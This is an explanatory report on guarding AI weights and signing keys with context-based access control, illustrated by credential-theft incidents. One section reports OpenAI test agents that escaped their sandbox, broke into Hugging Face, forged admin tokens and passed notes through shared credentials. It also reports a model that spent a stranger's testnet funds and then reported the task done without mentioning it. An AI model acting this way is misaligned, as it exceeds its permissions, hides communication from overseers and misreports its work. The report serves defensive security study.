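# Protecting AI model weights and signing keys from credential theft with context-based access control

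## What is being protected, and what it means to grant access by context

Context-based access control is a method of protecting a digital secret by checking facts about each request to use it. The facts include which device sent the request, what software that device is running, where it stands, what time it is and who has approved. A correct password is at most one condition among several. (The word "context" has nothing to do here with a language model's context window, the amount of text that the model can process at once.)

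Companies that build large AI models have two kinds of secret worth protecting this way. One is the model itself, which they store as a very large file of numbers. The other is a handful of short cryptographic keys that they use to prove that a piece of software, a login or a model file comes from them.

### Model weights and signing keys

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve. The final values are the model weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of the largest models' weights in the terabytes, and focused on weights because they combine the results of every expensive step of development. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost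 and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret and may be possible to infer from the weights. The developer's monitoring and account bans operate on its own servers and do not affect a copy elsewhere.

A signing key is the private half of a key pair. Its holder combines it with a message to produce a signature, which anyone with the public half can check but cannot produce. The key is often only 32 bytes long, but it is valuable because other people's machines will accept what it signs.

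An AI developer depends on several signing keys. A release key signs software, and a thief who has it can pass off malicious code as an official update. A token-signing key is used by the login service. After a user signs in, the service issues a token, a short signed statement of who the user is, which other systems accept in place of a password. An attacker with a copy of that key can forge tokens for any user, including administrators, as attackers have done with a stolen Microsoft key. A certificate authority's key signs certificates, which tie the name of a website or server to a public key, so a thief can use it to impersonate those servers. A model-signing key signs a weights file so that a server can reject an altered copy, but someone who steals the key can sign an altered model that the server will accept.

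The chip maker builds an attestation key into the processor, which uses it to sign statements about its own identity and software. An attacker with a stolen key can make their own machine pass for an approved one, so every access rule that relies on those statements fails.

The theft of model weights is harder to remedy than the theft of a signing key, because the owner can replace a stolen key and instruct every system to reject the old one, but cannot recall a copy of the weights.

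A hypothetical developer's best model occupies 2 terabytes, and its login service signs tokens with a 32-byte private key. Copying the model over a one-gigabit connection takes about four and a half hours, while the key can be written on a scrap of paper as 64 characters.

### Bearer and bound credentials

RAND's *Access Controls* divides access control into successive steps of identification (the requester claims an identity), authentication (the system verifies the claim) and authorisation (the system decides what that identity may do). Credential theft attacks authentication. When a thief enters an employee's stolen password, the system authenticates the thief as the employee. Authorisation then works as designed, but it gives the thief the employee's access.

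A password or an ordinary access token is a bearer credential, which grants access to anyone who presents it. A bound credential works only with a private key that stays in a particular device or workload. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) specifies one such scheme for OAuth, a common protocol that applications use to obtain access tokens. The application generates a key pair, and the login server ties the token it issues to the public key. The application must then sign each later request with the private key, which a thief who has only the token cannot do. Each signature covers the request's method and address, a timestamp, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.

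Fett and colleagues also acknowledge that the scheme does not stop malicious code inside the application from using the private key, even if the code cannot extract it. They see no likely defence at that layer except keeping such code out. The code can also sign proofs in advance, with future timestamps, and send them to the attacker for later use. To prevent this, the server must require each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server chooses.

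### Encryption, hardware modules and virtual machines

Encryption lets a developer protect a large file by guarding a short key. The hypothetical developer generates a random 32-byte data key and uses it to encrypt the 2 terabytes of weights. It then encrypts the data key under a master key and stores the encrypted data key next to the file. To open the weights, a server sends the encrypted data key to the service that holds the master key, gets the decrypted data key back, and uses it to decrypt the file. Engineers call this envelope encryption. It lets the developer replace the master key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key instead of the 2 terabytes of weights. RAND counts encryption of this strength, with all keys in a dedicated management system, among the fundamentals.

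The master key or a signing key can be kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without exporting them. An attacker who controls a system with permission to call the HSM cannot copy the signing key, but may still be able to get data of their choice signed. Cryptographers call a service that can be used this way a signing oracle.

The server that decrypts the weights is often a virtual machine, also called a guest. Guests run on a host, which consists of a physical computer and the hypervisor, the software that runs the guests and keeps them apart. The hypervisor can ordinarily read a guest's memory, so anyone who controls the hypervisor can too.

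A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a workload. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before they go into memory and decrypts them only for computation. The data should stay confidential even when an attacker controls the operating system. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions are two commercial versions.

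The hardware also records a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software the machine loaded. Changing even one byte of the software changes the hash. Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of the machine's identity and measurements that another party can check. (The word is used more loosely in AI governance, where RAND extends it to assurances about a model's fairness or robustness.) A key-release service checks the requester's attestation and releases a decryption key only if the attestation satisfies a policy.

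### The access rule and the facts behind it

With these terms in hand, the rule for access by context fits on a line:

allow = identity AND device AND software measurement AND place AND time AND approvals

Each term is true or false for a given request, and a single false term means refusal. For the invented developer's weights, the policy might release the data key only to the program that answers users' prompts, on a server from the company's own list, with an approved measurement, in one named data centre, within ten minutes of a fresh attestation, and after two engineers have signed off.

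The general form is called attribute-based access control. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as basing access decisions on attributes of the requester, attributes of the thing requested and conditions of the environment such as time, location or threat level. The requester can be a person, a device or an autonomous service. Older systems list who has access ahead of time, and people then accumulate privileges that nobody remembers to remove. Attribute-based systems evaluate their rules at each request, so the decision can change when an attribute changes. *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, an overview by the US standards institute NIST, describes this as a source of flexibility. For example, a server that falls behind on security patches could lose access to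 the weights without anyone editing a list.

Hu and colleagues leave authentication out of their guide and assume that requesters' identities are trustworthy. Protection against a thief depends mostly on that assumption. The rule is only as reliable as its six inputs, each of which has a weak form and a stronger one.

| Fact | Form that an attacker can copy or fake | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
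| Identity | Password or bearer token | Private key that stays in a hardware device |
| Device | Serial number, or a key file on disk | Private key in the machine's security chip |
| Software | Version number that the software itself reports | Measurement that hardware records and signs |
| Place | Network address, or a location that the device reports | Hardware key of a machine in a known, guarded building |
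| Time | Timestamp that the requester writes | The checking server's own clock and a fresh random value |
| Approvals | Click in a logged-in session | Signatures from several people's separate hardware keys |

Hardware can support checks of identity, device and software. However, a measurement records only what the machine loaded, so it can stay unchanged when an attacker exploits a flaw in approved software that is already running.

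The chip's key proves which machine is answering, but establishing where that machine is also requires inventory records and guards. The requester can't change the server's clock, but a thief can wait for office hours. Approvals depend on people, whom an attacker can deceive or impersonate. RAND considers an intruder who holds several employees' devices and uses them to propose and approve a malicious code change overnight. Its remedy is a delay of at least 24 hours, so that other people have time to notice. Hu and colleagues mention a more general precaution, which is to give each attribute a confidence score that reflects the authority behind it, how current it is and how often someone validates it.

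The six conditions may not be independent. If one laptop supplies the employee's identity, the device key and the office network address, an attacker who hijacks it meets three conditions at once. An attacker who can edit the policy doesn't need to meet any of them, so the policy itself also needs protection. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass the requirement.

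### Three positions for an attacker

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories. Compromising existing credentials is one category, and others include bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers, so access rules address only part of the danger. The same study defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels draw heavily on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed on the lower levels but much less on SL4 and SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft standard for the top level. It defines a weight enclave as the isolated part of a network where machines may handle weights directly.

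That scale ranks attackers by their means. For an access rule it matters at least as much where the attacker stands.

An attacker with a stolen credential may be working from their own computer, entirely outside the developer's systems. They see whatever the service returns to that credential, and they control everything their computer reports about itself. If the hypothetical developer protects its weights with only a bearer token, stealing the token is enough to get them. Context-based control is strongest against this kind of attacker, because they lack the hardware to produce a device-key signature or an attestation if the policy requires one.

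On a compromised host, the attacker, who may be a rogue administrator at a cloud provider, controls the physical machine's software, including the hypervisor. Without a trusted execution environment (TEE), they can read the guest's memory and find the data key, the decrypted weights and any signing key that a program holds there. With a working TEE, they can read only ciphertext from that memory. They still control the disks and the network, can see how much data moves and when, and can stop the guest or restart it from an old disk image.

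A compromised guest is a virtual machine that is allowed to use the secret and that an attacker controls, for instance through a flaw in the software that serves the model. Memory encryption does not stop the attacker, because the processor decrypts data for any software running inside the guest. The identity, device, place and often the measurement are all genuine. The attacker can read whatever the guest can read, which for the invented developer means 2 terabytes of weights, and controls the requests that the guest sends. If the guest is the login server and the token-signing key is in an HSM, the attacker cannot copy the key but can request signatures, much like the malicious code inside an OAuth application.

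### Using a key without showing it

Signing takes a short input and produces a short output, and a system that needs a signature can get one without having the key. The login server sends a hash of the token to the hardware security module (HSM), which returns a 64-byte signature. The 32-byte key never leaves the HSM.

An ordinary HSM cannot protect weights this way. To produce each piece of text, processors multiply numbers that represent the user's prompt by the weights, which must be unencrypted inside the processors. The HSM can guard the master key, but it cannot run the model, so the data key has to reach the machine that does. A TEE prevents the host from reading the weights on that machine, but it does not stop an attacker who is already inside the guest.

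RAND proposes to narrow the gap with HSM-like devices for machine learning. These sealed units would store the weights, perform inference and limited fine-tuning, and have no function that outputs the weights. The precedent is the root certificate authority, whose private keys are extremely sensitive yet must support a service at scale. In 2024 such devices still needed development, and RAND judged SL5 unattainable for the time being. The devices' functions would also need scrutiny, because even one that returns a single weight by its position would reveal the whole file if called enough times.

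The size of the weights helps the defender if outbound traffic is limited. RAND suggests, among other measures, a server that can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, stealing the hypothetical developer's 2 terabytes of weights would take about 570 years, or about 57 years under RAND's more cautious assumption that a thief might need only a tenth of the data. The limit would not protect the signing key or the data key, since each is 32 bytes and could be sent in about a third of a second. An attacker who already has the encrypted file, say from a poorly guarded backup, needs only the data key to read it.

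## Incidents involving stolen credentials and signing keys

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed that intruders were reading its email. They had a copy of a Microsoft token-signing key and used it to forge login tokens, so they did not need anyone's password. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and considers it a Chinese espionage operation. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), for which a panel of US officials and industry experts interviewed 20 organisations.

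### One old key and Microsoft's email service

When a user opens a mailbox, the mail server checks the signature on the user's token against public keys that the login service publishes. Microsoft ran two login systems with separate keys, one for personal accounts and one for organisations. A token signed with a key from the personal system should not have opened a government mailbox. At customers' request, however, Microsoft had begun to publish both sets of keys in one place, and it did not adequately update the code libraries that check tokens. Some applications, including mail, accepted any token with a valid signature from either system.

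The stolen key dated from 2016 and belonged to Microsoft's system for personal accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked seven years after it was created. The company replaced such keys by hand and infrequently, and it stopped entirely in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a large outage. It also had no alarm to alert staff to the age of active keys.

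The key and the validation flaw let the group open essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts, and kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and about 60,000 emails were downloaded from the State Department alone. The key could also have opened other Microsoft applications, but Microsoft believes the group chose not to use it on them to avoid detection.

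When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, although it had drawn up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 the company had written that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement for six months.

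Microsoft also suspects, without direct evidence, a link to an earlier intrusion. Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials after the purchase, and in 2021 the group captured a login token and replayed it to enter the corporate network as that engineer. Binding the token to the engineer's device would have stopped the group from replaying it on another machine, but not from sending requests through the device itself.

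Some conditions in an access rule would have done little against the forged tokens of 2023. The group occasionally worked from servers near its victims, so its requests might well have passed a check on network location. The Board's recommendations include bound tokens, but these protect against token theft, and a thief who has the signing key can issue a new token and bind it to their own key pair. Binding would mainly have saved the investigators time, because Microsoft at first suspected stolen tokens and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices to look for the source.

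Stateful tokens would have been a better defence. In a stateful scheme, the login service records each token it issues, and the mail server looks up every token it receives. A forged token has no record, even if its signature is valid. Google told the Board that it had rebuilt its identity system to rely on such tokens as far as possible. Outside companies' services that accept a cloud provider's logins can't do this lookup, so they would still have to trust the signature.

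The Board lists other measures that act on the key. Replacing keys automatically every month or so would have retired the 2016 key long before the attack. Separate keys for each customer would have confined the damage, and an isolated key store would have made the key harder to copy. The Board accepts that ordinary HSMs may not cope with the largest services, but it considers isolation sound in principle. It judges that each measure would have helped to prevent, limit or detect this intrusion, and each was already used by at least one major cloud provider.

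A check on context after login finally exposed the group. The State Department had paid for a premium log that records access to individual mailboxes, and its analysts had written rules that compared each application's behaviour with its usual pattern. One of those rules, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised the alarm. Few if any other victims had bought the log. Microsoft revoked the key in late June, so any signature made with it after that had to come from the intruders.

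### Forged logins in the SolarWinds campaign

Storm-0558 had a key that worked for all of Microsoft's customers. In the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, intruders stole signing keys from individual organisations' login servers. The US government attributes the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The intruders began by inserting a back door into Orion, a network-management program made by the US company SolarWinds, while SolarWinds was compiling it. The company then signed the altered program and sent it out as a normal update, which about 18,000 customers installed. Because the intruders controlled what went into the build, they could use the company's signing process as a signing oracle without taking the release key, so keeping the key in an HSM would not have prevented this step.

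They then pursued far fewer targets, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Many organisations run a server that confirms employees' identities to outside cloud services. After an employee logs in, the server issues a login assertion, which works much like a login token, and the cloud service admits anyone who presents a valid one. At some victims, the intruders took over this server and copied the private key used to sign assertions. They could then use their own machine to create assertions for any user, and Microsoft's cloud accepted them because the customer had configured it to trust that key. The altered updates went out from March 2020, and the security company FireEye exposed the campaign in December.

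Multi-factor authentication, which asks the user for a second proof such as a code from a phone, did not reliably help. The login server normally checks that proof and reports the result in the assertion, so a forger can write that the user passed. A forger can also fake any other contextual fact that reaches the cloud service only through the assertion. A device check helps if the cloud service requires proof directly from the device, because the forger has no approved device.

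If the login server's key had been non-exportable, the intruders would have had to return to a machine the victim could monitor each time they needed a signature. This would have hindered an espionage operation that depended on staying unnoticed.

### Nvidia's expired certificates

A service that receives a login token can check other information before granting access. Such conditions are harder to apply to software signatures, because any computer may have to verify one, sometimes without a network connection.

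In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into the chip maker Nvidia and published part of what it took, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but within days other attackers used them to sign malware, including hacking tools and a driver, a type of program that runs with high privileges inside Windows. Windows could still load drivers signed with these certificates because Microsoft had kept an exception for older ones so that old hardware would keep working.

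An expiry date limits when a key can be used, but Microsoft had waived that limit here for compatibility. Administrators could restore some protection by listing the Nvidia drivers allowed to load on their machines, but Nvidia couldn't impose such a policy on the owners of millions of computers. The useful conditions on a release key are therefore the ones applied before signing, which govern who may request a signature, from which build machine and with whose approval. Once the private key is public, anyone can sign without meeting those conditions.

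### OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents that could issue commands and act on the results, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a package server and looked for solutions to the test by breaking into Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in it five days later. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes Hugging Face's initial warning that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

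Stolen or exposed credentials, along with software flaws, mattered at almost every stage. In its later technical report, OpenAI describes how an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. Their owners had exposed them by accident, and anyone who found them could use them. The agent checked that the accounts could write to the site and passed the credentials to other agents.

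These accounts helped the agents exploit Hugging Face's servers, where they collected credentials the company used in production. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from a single server to control over several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Binding the credentials to devices would have helped most at the beginning of the incident. If each of the 14 credentials had required a signature from its owner's device, a copy found in a dataset would have been useless. Binding would have protected the production credentials less, because the agents were already running code on Hugging Face's servers.

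The agents also took signing material from Hugging Face's production systems. They used it to forge a token and download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. An HSM would have prevented them from taking the key, but they might still have obtained the token if the compromised servers had permission to request such signatures.

In another episode, the agents got past a restriction on location. Hugging Face protected its code repositories partly by allowing access only from its virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted network that lets remote machines connect as if they were on the company's premises. The agents used stolen VPN credentials to enrol an outside machine, which then met the network restriction. The restriction therefore depended on a secret that a thief could copy. If enrolment had also required a hardware key from a company-issued computer, the stolen VPN credentials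 alone would not have been enough.

OpenAI's own systems had the same weaknesses. On 13 July, agents extracted the key that the package server used to sign administrators' tokens. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material left behind by the earlier activity and used it to make a new administrator token, which the server accepted. Because the agents could make new credentials whenever they liked, they didn't need to keep a malicious program running on the server. Replacing the key would have ended this kind of access, but removing the agents' software or deleting their accounts would not have.

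OpenAI had also given its agents one shared credential for downloading software packages. From May onwards, the agents used it to leave messages for one another on the package server, without exploiting any flaw. The credential was valid and was used from the right machines, but for the wrong purpose. An access rule can account for purpose only by restricting the operations that a credential permits. A read-only credential would have closed this channel, though agents later found a way to pass notes through directory names.

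Most of these details come from OpenAI, whose models carried out the attack. OpenAI had outside help checking them. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reviewed the models' behaviour.

### Forged tokens and a stranger's wallet

More cases came to light in October 2026. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked models to look up public data, but they broke into the live systems, forged tokens and took non-public records.

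The right defence against a forged token depends on how the forger made it. Someone who has copied the signing key can produce a valid token, which only a stateful check or some independent proof will catch. Without the key, a forger can succeed only if the server checks tokens badly. OpenAI's technical report on the July events describes such a case from June, when agents presented a forged token with an invalid signature to the company's package server and a flaw in the server led it to return a genuine administrator token. Locking the signing key in an HSM would not have prevented this, because the server itself signed the genuine token.

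The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) describes a smaller incident on 26 June. OpenAI had asked a model to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, and the model needed funds on a test network, where coins have no real-world value. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or allowed it to spend from any it found. The model generated accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use in examples, checked the balances of 362 addresses and spent from one that had enough.

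A recovery phrase is a list of words from which software can recompute a wallet's private keys, which makes it a bearer credential. The network accepts a valid signature without checking whether the signer is authorized. In the reasoning OpenAI logged, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the action was "acceptable" because the phrase was public and the coins were worthless. It then reported the task as complete without mentioning the other person's funds. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days later.

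No one lost anything of value, but the owner had not agreed to any of this, and the only control was an instruction to the model. A rule enforced outside the model, such as a signing service that uses only approved wallets, would not have depended on the model's judgement. OpenAI would still have had to block direct access to the network, because a program with the phrase can make its own signatures.

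### API keys for models

An API key is a bearer credential that lets a program send requests to a company's model, with usage charged to the key's owner. Someone who steals a key can use the model but does not get the weights, and the developer can revoke the key. METR, which tests models for AI companies before release, lost an API key in March 2026.

METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher who was running agents on a personal cloud server. The server was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the AI-written application silently disabled the login and left the server open to anyone on the internet for several days. An attacker found the site, asked an agent there for its API key, and received it. The attacker also installed a login key so they could return to the server. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the models' developer had given METR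 for free.

METR has explained why it took so long to notice. It regularly runs large experiments, so heavy use and odd error messages were normal. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and the developer offered no way to set a spending limit on such a key. A small user might have had a better chance of noticing. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose key for Google's Gemini models was used to run up $82,000 in charges in two days in February, about 455 times their usual monthly bill.

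Restricting the key to METR's own managed machines would have prevented the attacker from using it elsewhere. It would also have prevented the researcher from using it on the personal server, so the researcher would have had to ask for an exception or move the work. A narrower rule that allowed the key to be used from this one server would have accommodated the researcher but done little against the attacker, who had permanent access to the same server. A ceiling on spending works in both situations because it limits the financial loss even when the thief isn't identified.

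One safeguard did work. METR keeps ordinary credentials separate from those that give access to unreleased models, models without their production safeguards, and hidden reasoning text. The researcher had only ordinary credentials, and METR found no sign that the attacker's access went beyond the single key.

In 2025 an employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI exposed an API key on the code-sharing site GitHub. The key gave access to private models, some of which appeared to be fine-tuned on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. The exposure does not prove that anyone misused the key.

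In May 2026, METR faced a second, more deliberate campaign. The attackers tried passwords leaked from other sites, attempted to obtain login tokens, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search for flaws. A tip-off suggested that they wanted money and may have been after access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model output, and the attackers probed it in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read any non-public data. An outside evaluator with keys to unreleased models is evidently a target itself, so a developer's access rules need to cover it.

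### Weights that people with access passed on

Neither of the two best-known leaks of model weights involved a stolen credential. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through a file-sharing network. In January 2024 a language model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of his company's older models. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

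In both cases the access check worked correctly, because the person was who they claimed to be and had permission to have the files. They would also have passed a device check or a bound-credential check at the point of download. Meta and Mistral could have withheld the files and let outsiders use the models through a server, but then researchers and customers could not have studied and adapted the models as freely as they wanted. A watermark, which Mensch said Mistral had put in its file, can help trace a leak but does not prevent it.

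As of mid-October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of outsiders stealing a frontier model's closed weights, meaning weights the developer had never released or shared. Intruders have breached companies that develop these models. In 2023, for example, an intruder read an internal discussion forum at OpenAI, but press reports the following year described no access to the systems where the company builds its models. The evidence on how credential theft could lead to the loss of closed weights is therefore indirect and comes from attacks on email, software and model access.

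### The cases side by side

| Case | What the intruder had | Why it worked | Condition that might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | Copy of a token-signing key from 2016 | Mail servers accepted a key from the wrong login system | Lookup of every token in a record of issued ones |
| SolarWinds campaign, 2020 | Copies of victims' login-signing keys | Cloud services trusted any assertion with a valid signature | Non-exportable key, with a separate device check by the cloud service |
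| Nvidia, 2022 | Two expired code-signing certificates and their keys | Windows made an exception for old drivers | Isolated signing key; enforcement of the expiry date |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exposed user credentials, then production credentials and signing material | Most of the credentials worked for any holder | Bound credentials at the start; hardware proof for VPN enrolment |
| OpenAI data-portal cases, October 2026 | Forged tokens | Live systems accepted them | Token lookup if the key was stolen; correct validation if it was not |
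| METR, March 2026 | API key for public models | The key worked for any holder and had no spending limit | Restriction to managed machines; spending limit |
| Meta, 2023, and Mistral, 2024 | Weights files obtained with permission | The recipients were entitled to them | None at the point of access |

The last column contains counterfactual judgements. The Cyber Safety Review Board had good grounds for its list of measures, because other cloud providers were already using them, but nobody reran the attack with the measures in place. A blocked attacker also looks for another way in. Almost as soon as Microsoft revoked the stolen key, Storm-0558 began sending phishing emails to regain access to the same mailboxes. In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried many routes, several of which failed, and losing one credential might only have delayed them.

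The table also omits thefts that no one has noticed. Microsoft learned of its stolen key from a customer that had bought an optional log, and by then it no longer had the records to show when the key was stolen. Thefts tend to become public when the thief has to keep using the victim's systems, because each forged login or API request leaves a trace there. Stolen weights leave no such trace once the copy is complete, so the absence of a confirmed theft of closed weights is weak evidence that none has occurred.

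## Access rules for people, devices and sessions

Most of the credentials stolen in those incidents worked from any machine. To prevent that, a company has to check the circumstances of each request, including at least one fact that a thief can't copy.

### How a system decides on a request

NIST describes the usual design in its guide to zero trust architecture, an approach in which a request is not trusted just because it comes from the company's own network. Every request goes through a policy enforcement point, a gateway that can open or block the connection. The gateway forwards the request to a policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine applies the rules and logs the result. The policy administrator, a program, then signals the gateway to open or close the connection and issues any credential needed for the session.

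In Hu and colleagues' scheme, the rules can depend on the operation requested as well as on the requester, the object and the environment. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical developer asks to test the model. The policy engine checks her role, the sensitivity of the weights, the time, any current security alerts and her laptop's patch status. It may let her run an evaluation but not read the weights file, because these are different operations on the same object.

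A gateway can control only the traffic that passes through it. NIST compares it to an airport checkpoint, beyond which passengers, staff and crew mix freely and everyone is considered screened. An intruder who gets past a gateway guarding a whole data centre can move around just as freely, so NIST recommends placing gateways as close to each resource as possible. RAND also cites the Open Web Application Security Project's advice to refuse access by default and check permission on every request.

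NIST describes two ways to combine the facts. A criteria-based rule requires all of them, as the six-condition rule above does. A score-based rule assigns points to each fact and grants access if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70, and a familiar network address scores 30 points, a familiar browser 20, office hours 25 and a signature from the laptop's own key 40. A thief without the laptop could still get access by matching the first three, which total 75.

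Network addresses and browser details are weak signals, because an attacker can rent a server in the victim's city and change the text a browser sends to describe itself. Reports about a laptop's patches are also weak, since malware that controls the operating system can falsify them. A rule for access to weights should require a signature from the laptop's hardware-backed key, whatever the request's score. Weak signals can still justify refusing a suspicious request or asking for more proof.

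### Google's BeyondCorp

Google had already rebuilt access to its internal applications along these lines in its BeyondCorp project. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) explains that each application requires a minimum trust tier and that a program assigns each device the highest tier it may use. Google started with four tiers (Google, 2019). Devices in the lowest tier could reach only public data, while certain sensitive actions required a device in the highest tier. More tiers would have allowed finer rules but would have confused the staff who had to apply them.

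To qualify for a high tier, a laptop might need an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent records in all of Google's data sources. A laptop without a critical patch may be able to reach only the services that repair it, and Google can block a stolen laptop entirely. The more a device can reach, the more often its user has to prove they are present and the sooner its credentials expire.

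Keeping the inventory accurate took much of the effort. The system had taken in billions of updates from more than 15 sources, at about three million a day. One source might list a laptop by its asset number and another by its disk's serial number, and technicians sometimes swap parts between machines. Google therefore gave each device a certificate as a permanent identifier. If someone installs the certificate on a second machine, the system detects that the other identifiers don't match and lowers the trust tier. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) adds that the certificate resists copying only if its private key is in secure hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern laptops.

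Google's gateway, the Access Proxy, removes the user's credential before forwarding a request, so that an application can't replay the credential through the proxy. It also lets Google change the rules for everyone at once. When a serious flaw turned up in plug-ins shipped with Chrome, Google took 30 minutes to deploy a company-wide rule that sent outdated browsers to a page with update instructions.

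These accounts come from Google's own staff. Osborn and colleagues believe that the project substantially improved security, but they don't compare break-ins before and after it. They give firmer evidence that the checks can run quickly at a very large company. Changes to a device's status typically reached the gateways within a second, or in several minutes when the system had to poll a data source for updates.

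### Signatures that a thief cannot reuse

The holder of a bound credential must sign fresh data with a private key to use it. Different standards apply this check at login or to each connection, each request, a browser session or a program.

FIDO2 is the standard behind security keys, small devices that people plug into a computer or hold against a phone. When a user enrols the device with a website, it creates a key pair for that site and gives the site the public key. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser adds the address of the site it is visiting. The device signs a hash of the challenge and address, along with a hash of the site's domain and a record that the user touched the device. The server checks the signature with the stored public key and confirms that the challenge and address are correct.

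On a look-alike site, the browser gives the device the look-alike's address. The device has no key pair for that domain, so the attacker gets no signature that the real site would accept. A six-digit code doesn't protect against this, because people can type it into any page. Passkeys use the same protocol, but with some of them the private key is copied between a person's devices through a cloud account. A developer that wants each key to stay in one piece of hardware has to reject these synced passkeys.

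FIDO2 protects the login, but the browser or application then holds a session token, which is an ordinary bearer credential unless the developer also binds it.

One way to bind a token to a client is mutual TLS, specified for OAuth tokens in RFC 8705. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and uses the matching private key to sign a hash of the messages that opened the connection. The login server has already put a hash of that certificate in the token. The server that receives the token checks the signature and compares the certificate with the hash in the token. One signature covers every request on the connection. However, many companies have a proxy that decrypts traffic before it reaches the application, and the proxy must then pass on the certificate details reliably.

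DPoP, described earlier, uses a signed proof for each request, so it works through such proxies. The server checks each proof against the token and the request, and it can store the proofs' identifiers to reject any it has already seen. Fett and colleagues extend the protection to refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so a compromised proxy could still alter it.

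Websites usually keep people logged in with cookies, small pieces of data that the browser returns with each request. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials protect these cookies. At login, the browser creates a key pair, in the TPM if possible, and the server stores the public key. The server then issues cookies that expire quickly, perhaps after a few minutes. To renew one, the browser signs a new challenge with the private key, and the server checks the signature. A stolen cookie works until it expires, but the thief can't renew it.

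Programs also need credentials, but they can't touch a security key as a person can. SPIFFE is a standard for giving each program (or workload) its own short-lived identity. In a common implementation, an agent on the machine queries the operating system to identify the calling program and the account it runs under. The agent then obtains a certificate for the program, signed by the company's certificate authority and typically valid for an hour. The program uses the certificate's private key to sign the handshake that opens a mutual TLS connection, and the other side checks the certificate's issuer, expiry time and name.

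SPIFFE can identify a program with a certificate, which removes the need to store a long-lived password in a configuration file. However, the private key is usually in the program's memory, and an attacker who copies it can impersonate the program until the certificate expires. SPIFFE can also supply an identity as a signed token, which is a bearer credential. NIST is concerned that companies may accept weaker authentication from software agents than from people, such as an API key where an employee would need a second proof of identity. An attacker might also trick an agent into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf.

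### One stolen token, used in three attacks

The hypothetical developer's engineer logs in at 9:00 with her security key. The login server issues a session token that gives her access to the evaluation system until 17:00.

In the first attack, the token is a bearer credential and a thief finds it in a log file at 10:00. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), an article by a company that sells login software, lists logs among several places where tokens leak, along with malicious browser extensions and proxies that decrypt traffic. The thief sends the token from their own computer. The server finds that the login server's signature is valid and the token has not expired, so it grants access for the next seven hours. The engineer's security key doesn't prevent this because she has already logged in.

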